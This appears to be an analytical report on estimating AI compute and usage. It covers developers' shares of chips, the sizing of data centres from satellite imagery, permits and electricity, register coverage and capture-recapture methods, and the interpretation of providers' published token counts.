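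Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. It is unclear whether this meant half of the chips' capacity, power or cost. The Cloud half also includes some of DeepMind's work, because businesses buy access to Gemini through Google Cloud. DeepMind's share of all Google's compute is therefore

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*,

where *c* is Cloud's share of the total, *a* is DeepMind's share of the Cloud part and *b* is its share of the rest. Epoch AI uses medians of 50% for *c*, 35% for *a* and 57% for *b*. The result is 46% of 3.4 million, or about 1.58 million H100e.

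Google's only disclosure has little influence on the result. Raising *c* from 45% to 55% lowers DeepMind's share only from 47% to 45%. The estimate depends mostly on *a* and *b*, for which Epoch AI has to rely on indirect evidence:

- **DeepMind's share of Cloud (*a*, 20–60%).** Google probably sold less model access to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Epoch AI concludes that this work needed less than 1 million H100e, while the whole Cloud half may have had up to 2 million.
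- **DeepMind's share of the rest (*b*, 40–80%).** Google's parent company spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. This was about 90% of OpenAI's research and development spending, which paid for around 900,000 H100e among other things. If DeepMind's research used a similar amount, it took over half of the non-Cloud part. But Google also needs compute for advertising, search, maps and self-driving cars.

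SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's compute. Adding Gemini's consumer products could push DeepMind's share above the 50% of Google's compute that lies outside Cloud, which would leave nothing for advertising or search. So either the estimate is too high or Google's 50% figure measures something else. For 2024, when Google gave no split, Epoch AI widens the range for DeepMind's overall share to 25–75% and calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess".

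Outside Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta uses its AI chips mainly to recommend posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), of which roughly 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the lab had 52% of the running capacity, with a range of about 33% to 80%. Each ten percentage points of that share equals about 170,000 H100e.

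Early in 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which seems to imply a smaller share for other AI work. But the core business also buys things other than AI chips. If 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business, the core business could have taken as little as 30% of the AI spending. Later in 2025, Meta also pushed hard to hire AI researchers and promised them plenty of compute. Industry analysts guessed that the split was roughly even, and Epoch AI describes its own range as rough and "vibe-sy".

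Meta also began signing deals to rent compute in late 2025. One of its suppliers, CoreWeave, reported $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, with 45% from one customer, 20% from another and no more than 10% from any other. The two largest customers were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta paid CoreWeave at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of what its contract would cost at full scale. Epoch AI therefore adds only about 91,000 H100e of rented compute to Meta's total for the end of 2025.

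### Models that run on another company's cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude, as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. It is debatable whether the chips that run resold models count as the developer's compute, since they help it earn money but it may be unable to move them to research. Epoch AI's totals include these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, in line with each company's accounts.

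Epoch AI uses the payments cloud companies receive for selling Anthropic's models to estimate how much compute serves those sales. Anthropic reportedly gives the cloud companies about half of its gross margin on the sales. If that margin is between 40% and 80%, the cloud companies get 20–40% of the revenue. They received $360 million in 2025, so the sales were worth between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue. Because most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, these sales would account for only about 10% of the total. But the assumptions are equally compatible with $1.8 billion, which would bring the share of compute closer to a fifth.

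Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's chips serving OpenAI's models added about 25% to OpenAI's own compute. A few months earlier, in May 2026, Epoch AI had treated 25% as its best guess and 50% as the upper limit.

The choice affects comparisons between the two developers:

| Treatment of models sold through other clouds | Anthropic's compute as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rule: included for Anthropic only | 68% |
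| Excluded for both | 61% |
| Included for both, with the high estimate for OpenAI | 55% |

A study of how much research each developer can do should exclude this compute, while a study of demand for their models should include it. The case for counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's compute has also weakened, because OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from these sales since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

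### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

In May 2026, before publishing its estimates for individual developers, Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million H100e, or about 20–30% of the 12 to 16 million it thought were running. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute. If their AI labs used half of that, they accounted for roughly another 15% of the world total.

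The September estimates support this conclusion. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of 16 million. If the typical deployment lag was two quarters, only 12 million were running. A longer lag also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, and taking the low end of Epoch AI's range for both companies cuts the sum to about 5.7 million, or 47% of the 12 million. The share would be 51% without this adjustment. Compute that other clouds use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add as much as 5 percentage points to the 47%. The five would therefore have slightly more than half only if the lag was long and the extra compute was near its upper limit.

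Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining compute. Some of it likely goes to smaller developers, models that anyone can download and run, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute this takes.

The leading developers' share has probably grown since then. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost five times as much as a year earlier. The world's stock of AI compute grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

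However, these bills probably overstate the growth in compute, because some prices have risen sharply. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, starting in October 2026. Epoch AI presumes these are Blackwell chips totaling about 280,000 H100e, which would make the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Large customers with long contracts paid around $1.20 to $1.50 in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter bill also included $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, so converting that bill at 2025 prices would give far more chips than Anthropic had.

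## Counting data centres from images, permits and electricity use

A modern AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground, and it usually has rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. This combination distinguishes it from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. An analyst can estimate the building's power from this equipment without using any chip designer's accounts, but converting that power into a number of chips usually requires chip sales data.

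### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and searches of satellite images. It then estimates the IT power of each building:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

Analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. They then estimate cooling capacity from these features, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally estimates a facility's total peak power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other firms.

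At Google's data centre in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by standard conversions. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, so an accurate estimate of cooling capacity is not enough to estimate IT power accurately. Spare cooling towers might explain part of the gap.

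According to product specifications, true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate from Epoch AI's model. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW. The model can't estimate the capacity of Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, though one such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

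Permits and power agreements provide some information that images don't. Air-quality permits list the number and size of a site's backup generators, which owners often choose to cover its peak load, though the largest sites increasingly install less. Grid operators' announcements of large new customers can also reveal planned capacity. All these documents describe plans that may change, while images show what builders have finished.

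The last step is to convert power into a number of chips. If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it installed, Epoch AI uses its database of chip owners to find which chips the owner was buying a quarter earlier, and assumes those are the ones installed.

### One site worked through

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and unusually good evidence. Its capacity follows in four steps:

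1. **Chips.** Crusoe, the developer of the campus, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is roughly 127,000 H100e.
2. **IT power.** At 1,210 H100e per megawatt, the rate for GB200 systems, these chips need about 105 MW. Crusoe reported 103 MW.
3. **Facility power.** Multiplying 103 MW by 1.4 gives 144 MW. Epoch AI has six estimates from different evidence, which range from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.
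4. **The whole campus.** Eight buildings come to 824 MW of IT power, 1.2 GW of facility power and 1,019,000 H100e.

The campus has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, and their combined capacity matches the facility power. Counting only the gas turbines would have led to an underestimate, because the campus also draws power from the grid. Cleanview reports from permit documents that the turbines' initial capacity was 360 MW, less than a third of what the campus needs.

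It is harder to tell when a building starts operating. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two. Epoch AI had therefore overestimated the operating compute by a factor of two, and it moved its estimated opening date for the third and fourth buildings to late May. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which matches Crusoe's figure.

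The last two buildings have no such confirmation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates their opening to 1 November by comparing Building 8 with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked the way Building 3 had looked seven months before its estimated opening in April. But Epoch AI now puts Building 3's opening in late May, which would move Building 8's to late November. About 255,000 of the campus's 1,019,000 H100e depend on this comparison.

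### The same power can run very different amounts of compute

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about a fifth of Abilene's IT power but only a twelfth of its compute:

| Site | Main chips | IT power, MW | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Omaha | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
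| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at Horinger to estimate that four buildings could support 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked this estimate against the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Satellite images also helped show which buildings were running, because spinning fans leave coloured traces and working cooling towers sometimes give off visible vapour. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were in operation.

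Satellite images don't show whether a data centre's racks are full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy of racks in the surrounding development zone. This reduces the four buildings' capacity from 286 MW to about 217 MW, of which 170 MW is running. If all the racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000.

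The type of chip matters even more. At Abilene's ratio, 170 MW would run 210,000 H100e. Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's chip sales that Horinger contains about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. If some racks held smuggled Nvidia chips, the images would look the same and the compute estimate would be too low.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2, which cut the ratio to 5.5%. The ratio is a poor measure of the gap between the United States and China, because Horinger has less than a tenth of the roughly 1 million H100e that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese companies in April. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 50% more compute than Horinger's for another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance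 may use. The difference in compute per megawatt is more informative, because it means China's plentiful electricity doesn't make up for its shortage of efficient chips.

### Registers as samples

A register of data centres covers only part of the world's compute, and calculating its share requires a separate estimate of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the first 13 sites in its register, all large and in the United States, held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by late 2025, or about a sixth. Coverage reached 26% in March 2026 and 44% in September, when the register had 86 sites. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated it at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That interval implies a world total of 1.3 to 3.3 million H100e for each million in the register.

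Epoch AI calculated the March coverage figure by dividing the 5.2 million H100e in operation at its sites by the 20.2 million sold up to the end of 2025, assuming a three-month deployment lag. Dividing the register's compute by this coverage would just return the sales total, so it wouldn't provide a second estimate. The register can still help detect a large mistake, because if the sites had more compute in total than the chip designers had sold, at least one of the two databases would be wrong.

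The compute listed in Epoch AI's register doubled between November 2025 and March 2026. Epoch AI was adding existing sites during those months as well as recording new construction, so the increase does not measure growth in the world's compute.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used several outside totals to estimate the coverage of an earlier register, which relied mostly on public announcements. They compared it with:

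- **chip production**, where the register's 1.2 million chips were 9–13% of the 9.6 to 13.1 million that designers had made;
- **the chips of eight large companies**, where it contained about 340,000 of 2.1 to 2.5 million, or 14–16%;
- **China's total computing capacity**, as estimated by the research firm IDC, of which it had 10–20%;
- **the 25 largest training runs**, for about half of which it had a matching system.

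The register covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Coverage was low because owners often keep systems secret or announce only the largest, and because searches miss reports in languages other than English and Chinese.

Coverage also varied greatly between chips, so each kind needs its own coverage rate. The register held 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, because Google uses its chips internally and has little reason to advertise them. Average coverage was about 10%, but multiplying every count by ten would turn the register's 830,000 H100s and H200s into 8.3 million, when outside sources put production at 2.5 to 4.5 million. It would also turn the register's 95,000 TPUs into 950,000, when Google had more than 4 million.

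Pilz and colleagues nevertheless consider the register broadly representative. Their claim is more convincing for countries than for companies. Coverage in China was close to the overall figure, which supports their finding that the United States had about 75% of the compute and China 15%, but coverage of companies ranged from 43% for Meta to zero for Apple.

### Estimating how many sites are on neither list

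Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, without an outside total. Biologists developed it to count animals: they mark a first catch, release it, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second. Suppose one list has 80 data centres, another has 50, and 40 are on both. The second list contains half of the sites on the first. If it also contains half of all other sites, the total is

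80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100.

The two lists together contain 90 different sites, so 10 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list makes a site no more likely to be on the other. Large, visible sites break that assumption. Suppose there are really 100 large sites and 100 small ones:

| | Large | Small | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| On list 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| On both | 40 | 2 | 42 |
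| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 143 |
| True total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The combined estimate is 143, because the overlap consists almost entirely of large sites and makes both lists look more complete than they are. Estimating large and small sites separately gives the right answer here. But the estimate for small sites depends on only two sites that appear on both lists. If the lists shared one more small site, that estimate would fall from 100 to 67.

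People who compile real lists also take entries from each other. Epoch AI, for example, learned of one Google site from another company's database. Each copied entry adds to the overlap, which lowers the estimate. Missed matches reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. If analysts failed to recognise 5 of the 40 shared sites in the first example because the lists used different names, the estimate would rise to 114.

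The data-centre model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies is an obvious second list to use with Epoch AI's register in a capture-recapture estimate. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the model also relies on satellite images. The two lists may therefore miss many of the same sites, which would make the estimate too low.

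Missing sites matter less if they are small. In the example with 200 sites, the two lists together miss 82, or 41%. If each large site has 100,000 H100e and each small one 5,000, the lists miss only 13% of the compute.

The real gap is much larger, even though Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first. The 99 sites in its register have 15.7 GW of IT power, or about 160 MW each, and account for 46% of the world's compute. If the remaining compute needs the same power per unit, it uses another 18 GW. At 50 MW per site, that would be about 370 more data centres, so the register would be missing 79% of the sites and 54% of the compute.

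### Electricity estimates from equipment shipments

Electricity use can provide a total without finding every site, but meter readings don't distinguish AI from other computing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) therefore build their estimates from equipment. The basic calculation multiplies the number of servers shipped within a typical server's lifetime by their average power, then adds the power used for storage, networking and cooling. For example, 100,000 AI servers drawing 7 kilowatts each use 0.7 GW. If cooling and other building loads add 30%, the total is about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

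The Berkeley laboratory's December 2024 report estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. It attributed more than 40 TWh, almost a quarter of the total, to servers with AI chips, excluding their cooling. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024.

The electricity use of all data centres sets a high ceiling on AI capacity. The IEA's total of 415 TWh a year is an average of 47 GW. If all of it went to AI, and IT equipment used 36 GW of it while running at an average of 70% of capacity, the IT capacity would be 52 GW, enough for 36 million H100s. Epoch AI's sales table has only 12.6 million H100e sold by mid-2025. The ceiling would be even higher if the chips were newer or were idle more often, since an idle chip adds to capacity but uses little electricity.

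Counting only the electricity used for AI would lower the upper limit, but estimates of AI's share are based on shipments of AI servers. They therefore rely on much of the same evidence as the chip-sales estimates, and add assumptions about how long servers last and how heavily they are used.

Forecasts made this way can quickly become outdated. According to SemiAnalysis, the IEA's *Electricity 2024* suggested that AI data centres would use 90 TWh by 2026, an average of about 10 GW. By late November 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's register had a facility capacity of 20.4 GW. At the 60–80% average load Epoch AI considers typical, these sites alone would draw 12 to 16 GW. Compulsory energy reports could provide metered consumption to use instead of the assumed load.

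## Token counts published by providers

The main public evidence of how much people use AI models is the token counts that a few large providers announce at conferences and on earnings calls. Data on chips, spending and power show only how much work AI data centres could do. Some providers report tokens per month and others per day or per minute, so the first step is to convert every count to tokens per day.

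Google has published the longest series of token counts. *I/O 2026*, by its chief executive (Pichai, 2026), gives monthly totals of 9.7 trillion tokens for May 2024, about 480 trillion for May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) for May 2026. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives two more totals from between May 2024 and May 2026.

Google separately reports traffic through its API, the interface that lets other firms' software use its models. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025. Google's *Q4 earnings call* put the rate at over 10 billion, and its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) put it at more than 16 billion. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported about 22 billion, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) quotes him as giving a rate of nearly 32 billion in October.

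ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in June 2026 that its Doubao models processed over 180 trillion tokens a day, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). The best-known counts from Microsoft and OpenAI are older. Microsoft told investors in April 2025 that Foundry, its service for developers, had processed 50 trillion tokens in March. OpenAI said at its October 2025 developer conference that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute.

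| Provider and scope | Date | As published | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 |
| | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 15 |
| | June 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 33 |
| | Summer 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 42 |
| | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 103 |
| Google, API only | Q3 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 |
| | Q4 2025 | 10 billion a minute | 14 |
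| | Q1 2026 | 16 billion a minute | 23 |
| | May 2026 | 19 billion a minute | 27 |
| | July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 32 |
| | October 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 46 |
| Microsoft, Foundry | March 2025 | 50 trillion a month | 1.6 |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 9 |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | June 2026 | 180 trillion a day | 180 |

Converting a per-minute rate to a daily total assumes that the published rate is an average. If a company quotes the rate from its busiest minute, the daily total is too high.

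### How scope changes a figure

In May 2026, Google's API handled about 27 trillion tokens a day, roughly a quarter of Google's total of 103 trillion. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as the AI summaries in Search, which had over 2.5 billion monthly users. The total had grown almost sevenfold from 15 trillion a day in May 2025. Comparing that earlier total with the 2026 API figure alone would wrongly suggest that usage had less than doubled.

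ByteDance's figures show an even larger difference. The company said that Doubao's usage had grown more than tenfold in a year, which implies at most about 18 trillion tokens a day in June 2025. Securities Times also reports that all the public clouds in China handled only 1,944 trillion tokens in the whole of 2025, and that ByteDance's cloud, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5% of them. Volcano Engine's share averages 2.6 trillion a day, about a seventh of the Doubao figure. The public-cloud count covers models that cloud companies serve to their customers, so ByteDance's own apps probably explain the gap.

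Some announcements give cumulative totals rather than rates. These totals can only rise, so they are of little use without a starting date. Kapila reports in *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon* that Gemini 4 Neon passed 100 trillion cumulative API tokens within two weeks of its launch in November 2026. Spread over 14 days, that is about 7 trillion a day, or 15% of Google's daily API traffic the month before.

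Counts of large customers are even weaker evidence of total usage. In July 2026, Pichai said that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, and that more than 2,000 had passed 100 billion. Together, these counts imply a minimum of only about 1.8 trillion tokens a day, less than a tenth of the API's average over that year.

### What a count includes

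Google counts tokens "processed", which very likely means both the input a model reads and the output it writes. The split matters because output takes more computation per token, but estimates of it vary widely. Thompson (2026), a writer who compiles token counts, assumes three input tokens for every output token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses eight for general use and 25 for coding agents. Google's 103 trillion tokens would include about 26 trillion output tokens at a ratio of three to one, 11 trillion at eight to one and 4 trillion at 25 to one.

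Agents raise the share of input tokens because they resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 20 steps, and writes 1,000 tokens at each. The conversation ends up 25,000 tokens long, but the model receives 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second, and so on up to 24,000 at the last, for a total of 290,000 input tokens. Including the 20,000 output tokens, a provider can truthfully report 310,000 tokens processed, about 12 times the length of the conversation.

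Most of that input requires little computation, because the provider can cache the processed context and reuse it. Walker (2026) found in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that cached tokens made up 88% of agents' traffic to the newest models on OpenRouter. Google does not specify in its announcements whether its total includes cached tokens. If one provider counts cached tokens and another doesn't, their totals for the same work could differ several-fold.

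**Hidden reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps that the user never sees. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons this way, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Switching users to such a model can sharply raise a provider's token count even if the number of requests stays the same. This may explain part of the 49-fold rise in Google's total between May 2024 and May 2025. Over the following year, the total and daily requests to the Gemini app both grew sevenfold, so growth in requests alone could explain the later increase, though the app is only one part of Google's traffic.

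**Images, audio and video.** Models also process images, audio and video as tokens, and Google doesn't report these tokens separately. Images that its models generate are probably a small part of the total. Google said that people had made over 50 billion images with its Nano Banana models by May 2026. At 2,000 tokens each, that would be about 100 trillion tokens, or about as many as Google processes in a day. Video could add much more, and so could the images and recordings that users upload.

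**Internal use.** Google's own AI developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and over 3 trillion in May, according to Pichai. The May figure was about 3% of the company's total, if the total includes internal use, but internal use had been doubling every few weeks. Use can vary widely between employees. Thompson lists one OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day, while Meta's 85,000 employees averaged about 24 million a day each.

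Each developer splits text into tokens in its own way, so the same text can produce different counts. Costa notes that when a developer revises its method, the count for the same text can change by more than 10%. This error is small compared with the others, but it means that counts from different developers are never in exactly the same unit.

### The same tokens in two firms' counts

Because cloud companies resell other developers' models, one request can appear in two totals or in neither. Suppose that customers use 10 trillion of a developer's tokens, 6 trillion directly and 4 trillion through a cloud. The sum of the two firms' reports, in trillions, depends on what each includes:

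| | Cloud company includes models it hosts | Cloud company includes only its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer includes use through clouds | 14 | 10 |
| Developer includes direct use only | 10 | 6 |

When one firm hosts another's models, adding their token counts gives the right total only if exactly one of them includes the hosted tokens. Google avoids this problem in its API figures by counting only "first-party" models, which excludes the Claude models it sells for Anthropic. It is less clear whether its larger total, of tokens "across our surfaces", also excludes them. Microsoft's Foundry hosts OpenAI's models, so adding Microsoft's count to OpenAI's requires knowing whether OpenAI's count includes tokens processed on Foundry.

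Costa documents how a developer's usage reports can omit use through a cloud service. Anthropic gives business customers an automatic feed of their usage. If a company's programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through Amazon's Bedrock service, the feed omits that use, and the company has to find it in Amazon's billing data. An analyst who collected Anthropic's usage feeds from a sample of companies would miss these tokens. But Anthropic includes resellers' sales in its revenue, so an estimate based on that revenue would cover these tokens, and adding Amazon's token count to it would count them twice.

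Large users and gateways also publish token counts. Meta's staff used about 60 trillion Claude tokens in 30 days, or 2 trillion a day, and OpenRouter handled about 23 trillion a day in late September 2026. Providers' counts already include these tokens, so adding either figure to them would count the same tokens twice.

Models that anyone can download create the opposite problem, because a sum of announcements misses their use on other people's machines. Their developers cannot see this use, and a company that runs a model on its own servers has no reason to publish a count. Thompson also leaves most models that run on phones out of his totals.

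### Dividing revenue by price

When a developer publishes no token count, an analyst can estimate one from its sales:

tokens = revenue ÷ average price per token.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, or $90 million a day. Estimating token volume from this revenue requires an average price per token, which is hard to determine. Costa gives list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5. Even if all revenue came from this model, the average price would depend on the mix of input and output tokens and on discounts. Cached input can cost 90% less, and customers who accept slower batch processing typically pay half price.

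| Assumption | Average price per million tokens | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 input tokens per output token, no discounts | $6.00 | 15 |
| 25 input tokens per output token, no discounts | $3.46 | 26 |
| The same, with 80% of input from cache | $1.38 | 65 |
| The same, with everything at half price | $0.69 | 130 |

The third row corresponds to a request with 25,000 input tokens, 20,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. The 5,000 new input tokens cost 1.5 cents, the cached ones 0.6 cents and the output 1.5 cents. The total is 3.6 cents for 26,000 tokens, or $1.38 per million.

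Estimates based on revenue leave out free use. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access in those six months, compared with $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. If free and paid tokens cost the same to serve, free use adds up to 27%, which raises the 65 trillion to as much as 83 trillion. If free users get smaller models that cost a third as much per token, it could add 81%. Applying that to the last row gives 235 trillion, about 16 times the first estimate, though both start from the same revenue. Subscriptions add more uncertainty, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use.

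Estimating token counts from revenue can fail completely for consumer apps. iFeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cites a report that the Doubao app has over 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. At 6 yuan per million tokens, the list price for input to ByteDance's newest model, that revenue would buy at most 167 billion tokens. ByteDance's count for its Doubao models, 180 trillion tokens a day, is about a thousand times larger.

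A market-wide average price is no more reliable than a list price for estimating tokens from revenue. Customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.14 per million tokens in September 2026, and dividing Anthropic's revenue by that would give over 640 trillion tokens a day. The average is low because many customers use cheap models. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) reports that on another gateway, run by the software company Vercel, Anthropic took 65.1% of spending in July with 30% of the tokens. Its tokens there therefore cost about 2.2 times the overall average and 4.4 times the average for all other developers.

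Published price averages can move in opposite directions. OpenRouter's fell by 82% between January 2025 and September 2026. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports a Chinese state research institute's finding that domestic prices nearly doubled between late 2025 and 2026. Both can be right because the institute compared the prices of services, while OpenRouter divides what customers spent by the tokens they used, so its average falls whenever they move to cheaper models or use the cache more. Revenue-based estimates need an average calculated OpenRouter's way, but from the same developer's customers. Walker found that OpenRouter's customers paid 43–89% less than list price for three popular open-weight models, so using list prices would underestimate those models' tokens by a factor of 1.8 to 9.

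### What the world's chips could serve

The number of chips sold provides a check on all these figures. Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all 3.4 million sold by the end of 2025 ran a model like Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training). These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's computing capacity.

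A chip answers a request in two stages. It first processes all the input together, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It then writes the output one token at a time, and for each token it rereads the model's parameters (about 500 gigabytes) and a stored record of the conversation. Hundreds of users can share each reading of the parameters, but each user has a separate record. Long conversations therefore slow the chip in both stages.

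For each stage, Epoch AI takes the longer of the time needed for arithmetic and the time needed to move data. It then adjusts for real conditions using 111 test runs, in which chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory speed. The adjustment lowers the output of a 72-chip GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens. The world figures are:

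| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Output, trillion a day | Input and output, trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1,730 | 15,600 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 520 | 13,500 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 43 | 5,600 |

The output figures differ by a factor of 40, but the figures in the last column, which are closer to what Google reports, differ by a factor of less than three. With longer requests, the chips produce far fewer output tokens but process much more input for each one.

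Even the lowest figure in that column is more than 50 times Google's count for May 2026. The check therefore shows that the published counts are physically possible, but does little to narrow them. It cannot give a lower limit on usage, because chips may be idle, training models or not yet installed. 20 billion is not a strict upper limit either, because the calculation leaves out 60% of the world's capacity and smaller models produce more tokens on the same chips.

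Estimates of chip capacity can rule out some interpretations of a token count. For example, producing 600 trillion output tokens a day in mid-2026, all from models of this size working with 128,000 tokens of context, would require about 7 billion output tokens a second. The world's chips could have produced about 2.3 billion a second, assuming that the other 60% of capacity was equally efficient and that all of it grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates. Most of the tokens in a count of 600 trillion a day would therefore have to be input, or come from smaller models or shorter requests.

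### A range for the world total

Google and ByteDance together reported 283 trillion tokens a day in May and June 2026. China's national count was above 500 trillion a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). That count presumably includes ByteDance's tokens. Adding Google's 103 trillion brings the total to about 600 trillion a day and should cause little double counting, because Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China.

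OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest omissions. Thompson puts OpenAI at around 10 trillion output tokens a day in October 2025, or 40 trillion in total at his ratio of three input tokens to each output token. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold. Growth between those two rates would bring OpenAI to 90–190 trillion tokens a day by June 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was 40% above its average for the half-year, which raises the range from the revenue calculation to 20–330 trillion. Including both companies brings the world total to between 0.7 and 1.1 quadrillion.

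That sum still omits Meta's and SpaceXAI's products, some of the models that Amazon and Microsoft host, and downloaded models used outside China. No published count covers these. Allowing up to 400 trillion for these gives a range of 0.7 to 1.5 quadrillion tokens a day for June 2026. The upper end is a judgement. The lower end depends heavily on China's count and would fall below 0.5 quadrillion if that count included every token twice.

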